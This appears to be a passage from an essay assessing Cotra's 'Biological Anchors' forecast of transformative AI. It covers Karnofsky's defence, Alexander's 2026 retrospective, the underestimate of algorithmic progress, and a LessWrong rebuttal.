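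Karnofsky answered that the report was most useful as a rough upper bound. If a brute-force method would become affordable by a certain date, someone would probably have built transformative AI by then, using that method or a cheaper one. This argument didn't depend on modern methods being the ones that succeeded. He also thought people should compare the forecast with the usual attitude to transformative AI, that it was nowhere close and could be ignored. By that comparison, he found even the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 prediction of 2010 to 2020 impressive. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepted most of the specific weaknesses critics had raised but still found the method useful.

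This looks a lot like hypothesis rearticulation, since a rough upper bound is easier to defend than a date. But it differs somewhat from Cotra's claim. In a passage Karnofsky quotes, she says her results are most reasonably read as "a rough central estimate." Karnofsky didn't treat 2050 as an upper bound in his own forecast either. His median was about 2060, partly because he thought forecasts of transformative AI faced a burden of proof.

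By February 2026, even 2050 looked far too late. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blogger Scott Alexander reported that most serious forecasts fell between the late 2020s and the 2040s. He thought Cotra had been right that AI would improve mainly through huge increases in computing power, but wrong about the speed. He relied on John Crox's 2025 assessment of Tom Davidson's 2023 update of the model. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. Over five years, the difference compounds to a factor of more than 200. When Crox put the measured growth into Davidson's model, it gave a date of 2030.

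Most of the error came from algorithms, which Cotra expected to improve by about 30% a year but which improved by about 200%. Her main source was a paper on image-recognition programs, for which the computation needed to reach a fixed result halved about every 16 months, an improvement of nearly 70% a year. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers couldn't directly optimize a kind of system nobody had built. The 70% figure would have been closer, though still much too low.

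Cotra had acknowledged that she did "very little research" into algorithmic progress and spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. She filled the gap with a guess, as she later advised Karnofsky to do, and labeled it clearly. The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist even singled it out in an early critique. But labeling the guess didn't keep the forecast from going wrong, because the conclusion depended heavily on it. A writer who fills a gap this way should also work out how much the answer would change if the guess were wrong. Cotra gave readers tools for changing her numbers, but her model still put less than a 10% chance on dates as early as the typical forecast of 2026.

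Alexander concluded that correcting one or two numbers would have made the forecast prescient. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a 2026 reply on LessWrong, rejects even this much praise. It points out that nematode worms account for over 90% of the computation in the evolutionary estimate, and argues that a process that produces such a number has lost touch with reality. Alexander had noted that the highest and lowest estimates cancel out, and that using only the most plausible one barely changes the result. The reply compares this to an economist whose growth forecast includes the return of Christ at one extreme and helpful aliens at the other, and argues that a prime minister would doubt the middle of that forecast even if the extremes canceled out.

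The corrected date of 2030 is weaker support for Cotra's method than it seems. Crox used data that weren't available in 2020, and Alexander compared the result with what people expected in 2026, because the event itself hadn't happened. Still, "basically noise" seems too harsh, because the largest error was in an ordinary trend unrelated to brains or worms. Yudkowsky was closer on the date, but he had suspected that models like GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model in 2020, would soon stop improving much with size, and they kept improving.

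A commenter on the reply described facing a similar choice in 2015, when their employer wanted a forecast of the 2025 market for carbon fiber parts in cars. Reasonable assumptions gave answers that differed by a factor of more than a thousand. The commenter explained this in the report's introduction, gave no figure, and used the rest to describe how the market might develop and what a company could do in each case.
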